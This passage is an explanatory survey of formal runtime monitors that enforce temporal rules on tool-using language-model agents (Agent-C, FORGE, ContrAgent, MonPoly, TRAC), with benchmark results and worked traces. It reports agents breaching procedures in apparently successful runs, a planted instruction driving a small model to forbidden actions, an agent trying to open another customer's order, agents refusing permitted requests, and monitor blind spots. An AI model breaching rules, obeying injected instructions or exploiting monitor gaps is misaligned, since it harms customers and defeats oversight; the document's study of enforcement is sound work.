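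Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy, and Qwen3-8B again reached 100% conformance with them. One of the printed rules requires the agent to find the customer before looking up the customer's details, which is a real restriction. But the rule also contains six requirements joined with "or", each requiring the agent to look up the customer's details before a particular action, such as cancelling an order. An agent that never cancels an order automatically satisfies that requirement, and therefore the whole group. An agent would violate the group only by performing all six actions without a lookup first. This part of the rule therefore restricts the agent very little, and a perfect score can't show that.

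### What blocking does to the task

Utility is more informative, because a system can't raise it just by rejecting calls. The easiest way for an agent to satisfy *before* rules is to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports that an agent trained on airline tasks, partly with penalties for breaking general ordering rules, soon stopped making risky calls altogether. Agent-C's higher utility shows that its agents didn't follow the rules simply by doing nothing.

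The gain is small compared with the number of breaches that Agent-C prevented. In the retail tasks, Claude broke a rule in 8 of 115 runs without Agent-C and completed four or five more tasks with Agent-C. In the airline tasks, Claude broke a rule in 15 of 50 runs without Agent-C, but the gain was less than one task. After a rejection, the model still has to find a permitted way to do what the customer wants, if there is one. A run with a breach also counts as a failure in the utility score even if the customer got the right result, so some of the gain may come from fewer breaches rather than better results.

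Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by measuring only results. Their system, FORGE, uses if-then rules about what has already happened to block calls, and explains each rejection to the agent. They tested it on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The improvement came mainly from tasks in which FORGE had rejected something, so a rejection with an explanation can help an agent recover.

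Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard. In AgentSpec, developers write rules with a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as rejecting the call. The table gives conformance and utility for the open model Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 37.7% / 25.5% | 35.3% / 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% / 9.6% | 69.4% / 17.0% |
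| AgentSpec | 84.1% / 37.4% | 79.3% / 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% / 53.3% | 100% / 35.8% |

AgentSpec's rules can't refer to data the tools hold, such as who owns an order. In an adversarial task with a smaller Qwen model, the agent identified a customer correctly and then tried to open somebody else's order. Agent-C rejected the same call. In the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, so perfect conformance doesn't guarantee the best service. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, and AgentSpec's developers might have written its rules differently.

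### Contracts in LTL over finite traces

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses temporal logic directly. Its system, ContrAgent, has rules in LTL over finite traces, which has the same operators as ordinary LTL but assumes that every trace has a last point. F p requires p to hold at some point by the end of the trace, and G p requires p to hold at every point up to the end. X p is false at the last point because nothing comes next. Every formula is therefore either true or false once a session is over, even an "eventually" without a deadline, which a monitor of an endless trace might never be able to decide.

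Each ContrAgent rule is an assume-guarantee contract, a form that engineers use to divide responsibility between parts of a system. The *assumption* describes what the environment must provide, and the *guarantee* describes what the agent must do. For instance, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails to supply them, the agent hasn't broken the contract. A trigger, which creates an obligation during the session, is part of the guarantee rather than the assumption.

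While a session is running, a contract has one of three statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Idle | The assumption has failed for good |
| Fail | The assumption has not failed for good, but the guarantee has |
| Active | Neither has failed for good, though an obligation may be pending |

Because the assumption is checked first under this definition, a fault can excuse an earlier breach. Suppose the assumption is that the policy service *always* supplies valid authorisations. If the agent issues an excessive refund in the first minute and the service fails in the last, the final status is "idle". To prevent this, the rule's author has to limit the assumption to the time of the refund.

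ContrAgent gets the basic statements of a formula from the tool calls, such as which tool the agent is trying to use or whether an amount exceeds a limit. In one example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. It then shows the agent which contract applies and, where possible, what to do instead.

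ContrAgent checks its contracts by progression rather than with a solver. On one benchmark, checking 38 to 65 contracts typically took about a tenth of a millisecond per call. But progression may detect an unavoidable breach later than a solver would.

### Acting next and acting eventually

A *before* rule only restricts the agent, but many duties require it to act. ContrAgent can state such a duty in two ways. G( trigger → X tool ) requires a particular call as the agent's next action after the trigger, and G( trigger → F response ) requires a response at some point before the session ends.

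Suppose a shop wants its agent to log every refund immediately and to send the customer a confirmation at some point:

G( refund → X log )

G( refund → F confirm )

A session might go like this:

| The agent tries to | Log next | Confirm eventually | ContrAgent's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue a refund | log due next | confirmation due | allows it and asks for the log entry |
| look up another order | would be a breach | confirmation due | rejects the call and removes it from the trace |
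| log the refund | met | confirmation due | allows it |
| look up another order | nothing due | confirmation due | allows it |
| end the session | nothing due | confirmation due | reminds the agent to confirm |
| end the session anyway | nothing due | breach | records "fail" |

The first formula requires the agent to write the log entry next by ruling out every other call. ContrAgent can't write the entry for the agent, though, and an agent that keeps proposing other calls makes no progress. If the session ends before the entry exists, the contract fails.

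ContrAgent never rejects a call under the second formula, because the agent could always confirm later. The deadline is the end of the session, which works for a customer conversation of a few minutes. On the hospital ward, where an agent might run for months, "call eventually" would stay pending until somebody switched the agent off. The final verdict also comes too late for ContrAgent to prevent anything, so the reminder matters. Agent-C detects a missing call at the same moment but ends the run with an error instead of a reminder. FORGE has no formula for a future duty, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so it can require an approval before a refund but not a confirmation after one.

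"Next" is also risky when several contracts share a trigger. Suppose a second department adds G( refund → X notify ). After a refund, the next action would have to be both a log entry and a notification, so ContrAgent would reject every call. The conflict test that ContrAgent runs on its library before use would, as described, miss this. It checks whether some trace satisfies all the contracts together, and a trace without refunds satisfies both of these. A designer could find the conflict by repeating the test with the added requirement that a refund occurs, and could resolve it by using F instead of X for one of the duties.

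### Enforcing written procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which gives an agent requests in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each area has a standard operating procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. *Success* is the share of permitted requests the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden requests it did not carry out. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and received 40 tasks in each area.

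| | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The agent in the first row had never seen the procedure, which makes the rise in safety from 32% to 98% less surprising. An agent with the procedure in its prompt is a fairer comparison. It was almost as safe, but it refused many requests that it should have completed. On tasks with ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of the permitted requests, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them.

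With contracts, safety also depends less on the quality of the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety with the procedure in the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, but ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Success under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since the model still has to find the right call after a contract blocks a bad one. Even with the stronger model, success in healthcare fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes didn't try again after a rejection.

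Xiao and colleagues also ran the same library on 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which various models had broken the procedure. It caught only 75% of them, which makes the 98% look less secure. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the library doesn't cover, not to misread calls. The recorded runs may contain subtler breaches than the live ones, but a high score in one set of tests doesn't mean that the library covers the whole procedure.

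Two of the three authors list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent's code started from the company's open-source software, Sponsio. The software's package page describes Sponsio Labs as a commercial company and advertises a paid cloud service, so the authors have an interest in good results.

### Right result, wrong procedure

The same contracts can grade recorded runs without intervening. Xiao and colleagues did this with τ²-bench, using 37 policy rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. Each agent attempted every task four times. The table gives the share of tasks the agent got right all four times, then the share it got right all four times without ever breaking a rule.

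| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

Claude's scores of zero come from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without the rule, it scores 59%, 26% and 19%, so its successful retail runs broke almost no other rules. Whether this matters depends on why the company has the rule. A message sent alongside a call can't take the call's result into account, but many such messages are harmless. Other breaches are more serious, and in telecom, for example, o4-mini often took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

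An earlier study has the same difficulty. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Sharma, Barke and Zorn found a breach of procedure in 48 of 58 (83%) perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting text and a tool call in the same message was again a very common breach, so the 83% figure mixes matters of form with failures that could hurt a customer.

The pattern persists in newer models. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, on 120 tasks in regulated areas such as banking and insurance. One task involves American rules on disputed payments. A bank that requires written confirmation of a dispute reported by phone must tell the customer so and give an address. An agent that skips this notice can still file the same dispute as one that gives it.

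Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right result, but 466 of those, or 80%, failed the check on procedure. Fixed rules on order, permissions and matching data caught 137. The other 329 failed only in the opinion of a language model that judged the conversation. These fixed rules can therefore find hidden breaches in about one in four of the apparently successful runs, but they can't determine whether an explanation misled the customer.

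Yu and colleagues also have a better way to record consent than *action_confirmed*, because the agent can't create the evidence of consent by itself. In their standard setup, the agent can only draft an action, and a separate program submits it after the simulated customer has confirmed the same details.

### Time measured in calls

In both Agent-C and ContrAgent, a step is an event in the trace, not a unit of time. X refers to the agent's next action, whether it comes a second or a day later, and F[0,2] call would mean a call "within the next two actions".

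The heart-rate rule needs a clock, which ContrAgent's software provides through a basic statement that compares the time since an event with a limit. If the software logs every low reading, it can check the ten-minute window with R2U2's timestamp method. However, Xiao and colleagues describe the clock as an addition to the software, not part of their formal model. The formula contains only the true-or-false result of the comparison. ContrAgent's counters also work outside the formula. This makes a limit of two transfers per session easy to state, but a limit of two in any ten minutes requires the program to store the time of each transfer.

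Agent-C can get the same kind of answer from a function that reads the database. For example, the airline's policy allows a customer to cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it. A developer can write a function that compares the booking time with the current time, and a rule can require that function to return true before a cancellation. The agent has to make a tool call to cancel, so Agent-C can always check the time first.

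A duty to act within a certain time gives no such opportunity. In ContrAgent's formal model, only the agent's own actions, not incoming information, add points to the trace. If a patient's heart rate stayed high for ten minutes and the two minutes for calling passed without the agent doing anything, there would be no new point at which the formula could fail. A timer outside the agent would have to either prompt it to act or raise the alarm directly.

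## A medical-evacuation planning agent: permissions that expire

Agent-C and ContrAgent count steps in calls and need extra functions to measure time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) puts clock time into the rules. It describes a simulated tool-calling agent that plans military casualty evacuations. The agent sorts incoming requests, chooses landing zones, asks for clearances, launches flights and manages casualties' medical records. Before a call takes effect, a program tries it on a copy of the simulated world and rejects it if the result would break a rule.

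Separate checks cover where aircraft and records may go and what free-text notes contain. Most of the rules on time require a recent event:

| Action | What must have happened | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a flight | medical clearance for that flight | 6 hours |
| Launch a flight | launch authorisation for that flight | 6 hours |
| Launch a flight for an urgent casualty | a report of that casualty | 1 hour |
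| Make a casualty's record accessible to a partner | permission to release that record to that partner | 12 hours |
| Delete the last copy of a record | permission to stop keeping it | 24 hours |

The windows are settings for the simulation, not values from military doctrine.

### Why the rules need variables

With shortened names and times in minutes, the launch rule is

G ∀m ( launch(m) → O[0,360] cleared(m) ∧ O[0,360] authorised(m) ∧ ( urgent(m) → O[0,60] reported(m) ) )

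Here m stands for an evacuation mission. Suppose there are two urgent casualties, A and B, each with their own mission. The table compares this rule with a version that has no variables, in which any clearance, authorisation or report counts.

| Minute | Event | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reported | – | – |
| 5 | A's flight cleared and authorised | – | – |
| 20 | B reported | – | – |
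| 25 | launch for B | allowed, because of A's clearance and authorisation | breach: B's flight has neither |
| 70 | launch for A | allowed, because B's report is 50 minutes old | breach: A's report is 70 minutes old |

Nobody knows who the casualties are before the reports arrive, so a separate rule cannot be written for each one. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves this by adding variables to MTL. Its basic statements can contain values, as in launch(B), and its formulas can apply to every value of a variable.

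Each variable must also refer to the same thing throughout the system. In an early version of the evacuation system, one check looked up a release permission by the partner's name and another by the group of computers the partner belonged to. As a result, the system rejected all 33 lawful attempts to open a data feed in a set of randomly generated scenarios. The hand-written scenarios had not revealed this error because the only one that tested the feed contained no release permission.

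The printed rule on deletion has a similar gap, unless one permission is meant to cover every record. The rule requires permission to stop keeping records but doesn't link that permission to a particular record, so permission to delete A's record would also let the agent delete B's.

### How MonPoly finds a breach

MonPoly is a monitor for MFOTL. As Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) explain in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, it reads a log of time points, each with a timestamp and a set of simultaneous events. It then looks for values that break the rule. For the clearance requirement, it looks for missions that satisfy

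launch(m) ∧ ¬O[0,360] cleared(m)

Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, work through a rule of the same form. Applied to clearances, the method has four steps at each time point:

1. Delete stored clearances that are more than 360 minutes old.
2. Store any new clearances with the current time, replacing older ones for the same missions.
3. List the missions that are launching now.
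4. Remove every mission with a stored clearance from this list. Any mission left is a breach.

At minute 25 in the example, only A has a stored clearance and only B launches, so the output is B. This is R2U2's timestamp method with one timestamp per mission. Its memory use therefore depends on how many missions have a current clearance.

MonPoly requires every intermediate result to be a finite list. A mission could have any name, so the missions without a clearance can't be listed in full, but the missions launching without one can. Kekatos and colleagues therefore split the launch rule into three parts, so that each starts from the list of launches.

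### Comparing the monitors

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own monitor for the rules on time and compared it with MonPoly on eighteen evacuation traces, which had 32 time points in total. Nine of the traces contained an attempt to reach a forbidden result, and the other nine were lawful. Both monitors found violations at the same six time points and no others.

Kekatos and colleagues repeated the test with DejaVu, another monitor for rules with variables. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, describes its method, which stores sets of observed values as compact diagrams. Havelund and Peled (2020) present a timed version in *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs*, but the group used the basic version, which has no time windows, so they removed the time limits from the rules. DejaVu found five of the six violations. It missed a launch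 for an urgent casualty whose report was more than an hour old, because the rule without its time limit allowed that launch.

The DejaVu result also shows that the eighteen traces barely test expiry. Five of the six violations would remain if every permission lasted forever. No trace lacks a clearance or a launch authorisation, so two of the three launch conditions never fail. The agreement with MonPoly is good evidence that the group's monitor evaluates these traces correctly, but a mistake in the six-hour window could have gone unnoticed. Both monitors read the same labelled events, so the comparison could not reveal a labelling error.

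Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, test expiry more directly with short logs they wrote themselves. In one, an authorisation lasts eight hours:

| Hour | Event | MonPoly's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | authorisation | – |
| 6 | action | allowed |
| 40 | the same action | violation |
| 44 | new authorisation | – |
| 48 | the same action | allowed |

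They had to write such logs because none of the three collections of recorded agent runs they examined had timestamps.

### One tool call, one time point

A single tool call can make several facts true at once. For example, it might open a data channel and change which computers a record can reach. Kekatos and colleagues warn that these facts must all share one time point. If a program gives each fact its own time step, the time limits no longer mean what their author intended, and no error message appears.

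Suppose the agent makes one call a minute and each call produces three facts. A casualty is reported at minute 0, and the agent launches a flight at minute 25.

| | Time of report | Time of launch | Difference | Result with a limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 0 | 25 | 25 | allowed |
| One step per fact | 0 | 75 | 75 | breach |

The second method shortens the one-hour limit to 20 minutes and the six-hour clearance to two hours. If some calls produce one fact and others five, the real length of the window also varies within the same trace.

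This error causes false alarms for permissions, but it hides breaches of frequency limits. Suppose a rule allows at most two launches an hour and the agent launches at minutes 0, 15 and 30. With one step per fact, the launches are at steps 0, 45 and 90. No 60-step window contains all three, so the monitor finds no breach.

Events that happen together need to share a time point as well as a timestamp. MonPoly allows two time points to have the same timestamp, but a formula such as launch(m) ∧ urgent(m) requires both statements to be true at the same time point. If a program writes them at separate time points, the condition is never true, and MonPoly never applies the one-hour limit.

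### Rules that forbid but do not compel

The agent's written orders require it to evacuate urgent casualties within the hour, but the formula only restricts launches. If A has been waiting for 59 minutes, the formula permits a launch but doesn't require one. At minute 61, it forbids the launch, even though A still needs to reach a hospital.

The formula also measures the hour from the most recent report. If someone reports A again at minute 50, the agent can launch until minute 110. To measure from the first report, the rule would have to require that no report of A is more than 60 minutes old.

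A rule that requires the agent to act needs a future operator:

G ∀m ( reported(m) ∧ urgent(m) → F[0,60] launch(m) )

Because the "eventually" has a deadline, MonPoly can check this rule, though with a delay. Kekatos and colleagues use only rules about the past and the present, so they can decide every call immediately. They acknowledge that their system can't express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". Its verdicts "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" mean that a result depends on an uncertain reading of text. A duty about the future would also need the verdict "undecided".

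Detecting a missed launch does not get the casualty to hospital. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) distinguishes between actions that an enforcement program can suppress and actions that it can cause. For example, a program can prevent the use of personal data if other software needs its approval first, and it can cause data to be deleted if it has access to a delete function. The evacuation system only suppresses actions. With the right access, it could also request a clearance or order a flight, but it could not guarantee that a person grants the clearance or that the aircraft arrives. For those steps, it could at most alert someone early enough to help.

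### Deadlines that depend on data

The one-hour limit is the same for every urgent casualty, but other deadlines depend on the situation. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that sends a roadside computer a request to change a traffic light. The computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, so the time available is the vehicle's distance from the light divided by its speed.

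| Distance | Speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 50 km/h | 10.8 s |
| 100 m | 80 km/h | 4.5 s |
| 20 m | 110 km/h | 0.65 s |

The formula F[0,D] decision would express this if D could change with each request, but in MFOTL the bounds of an interval are constants. Cranefield's language for electronic institutions and Costantini's A-ILTL both allow variables there. Nikou and colleagues instead calculate the deadline when the request arrives and record it as part of the event. With shortened names, the rule becomes

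G ∀r ∀d ∀t ( decision(r,t) ∧ O request(r,d) → t ≤ d )

Here r identifies the request, d is its deadline and t is the time of the decision. The time limit is now a comparison of two numbers. Nikou and colleagues did not run this check on MonPoly, because it would mainly have tested the translation.

This version again refers only to past events, so it detects a late decision but not a missing one. To detect a missing decision, a monitor would also need regular clock events in the log so it can check each recorded deadline as it passes.

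The request also depends on recent proof that nobody has tampered with the roadside computer's software. The computer produces this proof regularly, and Nikou and colleagues require it to be no older than the time available for the decision. At 110 km/h, the vehicle must send its request at least 17 metres away if the proof is new, 78 metres away if it is two seconds old and 323 metres away if it is ten seconds old. These distances allow 0.56 seconds for the decision, which was enough in about 95% of 50 measurements.

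With this limit, the system logs every late decision as "stale" rather than "late". The proof is always older than the request, so by the time a decision is late, the proof is also too old, and the system checks the proof's age first. An engineer reading the log might then try to renew the proof more often when the real problem was a slow decision.

### Enforcement in simulated missions

Kekatos and colleagues also tested whether the evacuation agent could still do its job when the system rejected some of its calls. In one test, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, planned the missions, and some runs included a planted instruction to take a forbidden action. In a larger test, a simple scripted planner tried to send a casualty's record to a medical facility without knowing the release rules.

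| | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, planted instruction: runs with a breach | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama, no planted instruction: runs with a breach | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Scripted planner: runs with a breach | 77% of 400 | 0% of 400 |
| Scripted planner: runs in which the record arrived | 100% | 85% |

In the scripted test, the system rejected at least one call in 308 runs, and the planner still delivered the record lawfully in 248 of them. In the other 60, it could not reach any permitted facility. The recovery rate was high partly because the planner was programmed to request a missing permission or try another facility after a rejection. With Llama, the system rejected an average of 4.6 calls per run even without a planted instruction, so enforcement can interfere with ordinary work.

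The scripted test varied whether a release permission already existed, but not how old it was, so it does not show how an agent handles a permission that expires during a mission. A separate test with 400 randomly generated evacuation scenarios did vary the age of clearances and reports, and the system stopped every forbidden action and allowed every lawful scenario.

Zero breaches in only 12 runs is compatible with a true breach rate of up to 24%. The 400 generated scenarios cover a narrow range, since they are variations on seven basic situations that Kekatos and colleagues designed around their own rules. They also found that enforcement fails if some actions bypass the checks or if the evidence for a permission is unreliable. They have not yet tested the system on traces collected by anyone else.

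## Auditing logs when a language model labels the events

Most of the rules for customer-service and evacuation agents refer to tool calls, whose names and arguments a program can read exactly. Others are about what an agent writes. "Greet the customer warmly before discussing anything else" has a simple temporal form, but someone has to decide whether a greeting was warm. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) leave that decision to a language model. Their system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), asks the model which basic statements are true at each step and then checks the rules by progression. It needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor can use it on a log.

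### A short log, step by step

TextWorld is a text game in which the agent cooks a meal. Under one of the group's rules, the agent must examine any item in the step after taking it. Under another, it may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. As formulas, these are

G( take → X examine )

G( take_knife → F[1,4] cut )

TRAC uses LTL without bounded operators, so its version of the second rule has to spell out the four steps. At each step, TRAC gets the labels from the language model and progresses each rule. If the residual formula has changed, TRAC adds the step to a *witness*, a record of the evidence for the verdict. Each entry contains the step number, the input, the output, the labels and the new residual.

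The table shows what each rule still requires after each step, leaving out the standing rule itself.

| Step | Action | Labels | Examining rule | Knife rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take the knife | take, take_knife | examine | F[0,3] cut |
| 2 | examine the knife | examine | nothing due | F[0,2] cut |
| 3 | take a carrot | take | examine | F[0,1] cut |
| 4 | take an onion | take | *false*: breach | F[0,0] cut |
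| 5 | cook the carrot | none | nothing due | *false*: breach |

The witness for the first breach contains steps 1 to 4, but only steps 3 and 4 explain the breach. Steps 1 and 2 concern the knife, which the agent did examine, and are included only because they also changed the residual. In a long log, an auditor might have to skip many such entries.

A formula that has become *false* stays false, so the basic version of TRAC reports only the first breach of each rule. A second version restores the original formula and empties the witness after every final verdict. This lets it count later breaches, but it can miss some. At step 4, the agent breaks the rule about the carrot and takes an onion, which it must examine next. The reset deletes this new obligation along with the old one, so TRAC reports no breach of the examining rule at step 5.

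TRAC would miss more breaches of the heart-rate rule. It has only future operators, so it needs the rule's future version. If the rate stays high from minute 3 and the agent never calls, TRAC reports the first breach at minute 15. After the reset, a new ten-minute window starts at minute 16, and TRAC reports the next breach at minute 28. A monitor that checked every trigger would also report a breach at every minute between those two.

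### TRAC against language-model judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with the common practice of giving a language model the whole log and asking it to find the breaches. They used three simulated environments:

- In *Trucks*, a planning problem, the agent delivers 20 packages with one truck. There are 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 and loading package 1 at most once.
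- In *TextWorld*, there are four rules. Besides the two above, the agent must not drop anything or leave the kitchen.
- In *ScienceWorld*, the agent uses a thermometer. There are five rules, such as measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

Several language-model agents attempted the tasks with the rules in their prompts, producing logs with and without breaches. The judges then received the log and the rules in English. Some also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and some of these also received the correct labels for every step. The version of TRAC with resets used the same language models only for labelling.

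The group ran each method 40 times and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of correct findings that the method reports. The scores appear only in charts, with 95% confidence intervals. TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and even with small labelling models it did better than large models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably combining events over time rather than recognising them.

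The paper does print the accuracy of the labels:

| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In Trucks, more than one label in five was wrong, although Alamdari and colleagues describe the models as highly effective labellers. The smallest and largest models were almost equally accurate there, which suggests a shared cause that a better model might not fix. Under the printed prompt, the model judges whether the current *action* satisfies a statement, but whether an area of the truck is free depends on what the agent loaded and unloaded earlier.

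TRAC can reach the right verdict even when some labels are wrong, because many labels don't affect the verdict at the moment they are wrong. If a rule requires an area to be free whenever the agent loads a package into it, a wrong label for that area has no effect while the truck is driving. *Lean4Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for statements that a language model attached to the steps of planned workflows. People found 36 errors among 1,460 statements, but correcting them changed none of the verdicts.

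### Who decides what counts as a breach

The correct answers in this comparison also come from TRAC with resets, using labels from fixed programs instead of a language model. With perfect labels, TRAC would get a perfect score by definition. The comparison therefore can't detect a formula that mistranslates its English rule or a breach that TRAC misses because of a reset. A judge that noticed the unexamined onion at step 5 would be right about the English rule, but would lose points for a false alarm.

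The judges could also lose points for naming a different step from TRAC. They are told that a breach of the knife rule belongs to the fourth step after the agent takes the knife, but not which step to name for a breach of the examining rule. A judge might name step 3, where the agent took the carrot, while TRAC's answer is step 4.

The reference labels come from separate programs, so TRAC still loses points whenever a language model's wrong label changes a verdict. Comparisons between labellers and between judges are therefore fair. To find out how much of TRAC's lead over the judges comes from its own conventions, someone would have to mark some of the logs by hand from the English rules.

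### How judges lose track

A second set of experiments avoids this problem by leaving out TRAC. The group generated artificial logs in which each step describes an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, so labelling is trivial. The simple rule requires one event and then, at some later step, another. The complex rule is a tree of 16 permitted sequences. Half of the logs satisfied their rule, so a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

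| What increases | Smaller models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | On the simple rule, accuracy starts to fall at about 10 steps and ends near guessing | Accurate on the simple rule, worse with distance on the complex one |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Clearly worse even with simple rules | Worse with complex rules |
| Number of statements per step | Worse even with the simple rule | Accurate on the simple rule, worse on the complex one |

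Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help either.

These tests don't fully separate the causes. The logs became longer as the distance between events grew, so either log length or distance could explain the first result. In the test that varied the number of complex rules, the distance between events was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five and 40 with twenty, so some of the decline from one rule to five may come from the greater distance.

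The judges also had to answer without tools. A model that could write a short program to search the log would have an easier task, but that program would itself be a monitor. The models the paper lists date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle longer logs. The distance doesn't affect progression as long as the labels are right.

### Why long windows are fragile

Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with perfect labels, TRAC is sound, meaning that its "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always correct. It may still report an unavoidable breach late, because it has no satisfiability check like the one Winkler and colleagues use. Such cases are probably rare in practice. Wrong labels are a bigger problem, because the theorem doesn't cover them.

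The heart-rate rule's trigger depends on eleven labels. If each label is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all eleven are right with probability 0.99¹¹, or about 90%. For an hour-long window of sixty samples, that probability is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

| Accuracy of each label | All 11 right | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 54.7% |
| 98% | 80.1% | 29.8% |
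| 78%, as in Trucks | 6.5% | under 0.001% |

The effect of a labeling error depends on the operator. "High throughout" fails if a single label is wrongly low, so a long window tends to miss real triggers. If the rate stays high, the error only delays the trigger until there are enough correct labels in a row. At 99% accuracy, the average delay is less than a minute for the eleven-sample window and 23 minutes for the sixty-sample one. False triggers are much rarer. A window with three low readings causes a false trigger only if all three are mislabeled, and the chance of that is one in a million.

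A single false positive is enough to make an "at some point" formula true. Suppose a flight needs a clearance from the last six hours, and a language model checks the log once a minute for a clearance. If none was given, but each label independently has a 1% chance of reporting one, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 361 labels is wrong. The evacuation system avoids this problem because its clearances are recorded events, not a model's reading of a text.

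A ban that covers a whole log has a similar weakness. If an agent never drops anything in 100 steps, labels that are 99% accurate still include at least one false "drop" 63% of the time. The longest fixed-length window in the three environments' rules is the knife rule's four steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about windows of sixty samples.

### Making the rules tolerate errors

No useful rule can be completely immune to wrong labels. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) covers which rules are immune to different kinds of noise, such as lost, repeated or corrupted states. A wrong label is a corrupted state. If no finite number of corrupted states could change whether a rule is true, the rule would depend only on how an infinite trace continues, not on any finite part of it. One such rule is "the agent calls infinitely often",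 which no finite log can settle.

A rule can tolerate a limited number of errors, however. For instance, the trigger could allow one or two low labels in the window. If the rate really is high throughout and each label is 99% accurate, the chance that the trigger holds is:

| Low labels allowed | 11 labels | 60 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 54.7% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 87.9% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 97.8% |
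| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

However, a rule that allows one low label also ignores a real low reading. If one of the eleven readings is in fact low, the strict trigger would hold only through a labelling error, about 0.9% of the time, while the version that allows one low label would hold 91% of the time. In the original example, that version would also trigger at minute 12 instead of minute 13, since ten high samples would be enough. The doctors might accept this different rule to avoid delays from loose contacts.

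It is also a much longer formula. Plain LTL can allow any three of sixty labels to be low by listing every possible set of three as an alternative, but there are 34,220 such sets. A program can check the same condition by storing the times of the last four low labels. R2U2 could similarly allow one stray reading by storing the times of the last two.

Another remedy is to label each step three times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, this raises a label's accuracy from 99% to 99.97%, and all sixty labels are then right 98% of the time. But it triples the number of labelling calls, and it doesn't help if the model misreads the text the same way each time. The results from Trucks suggest that even different models can share errors.

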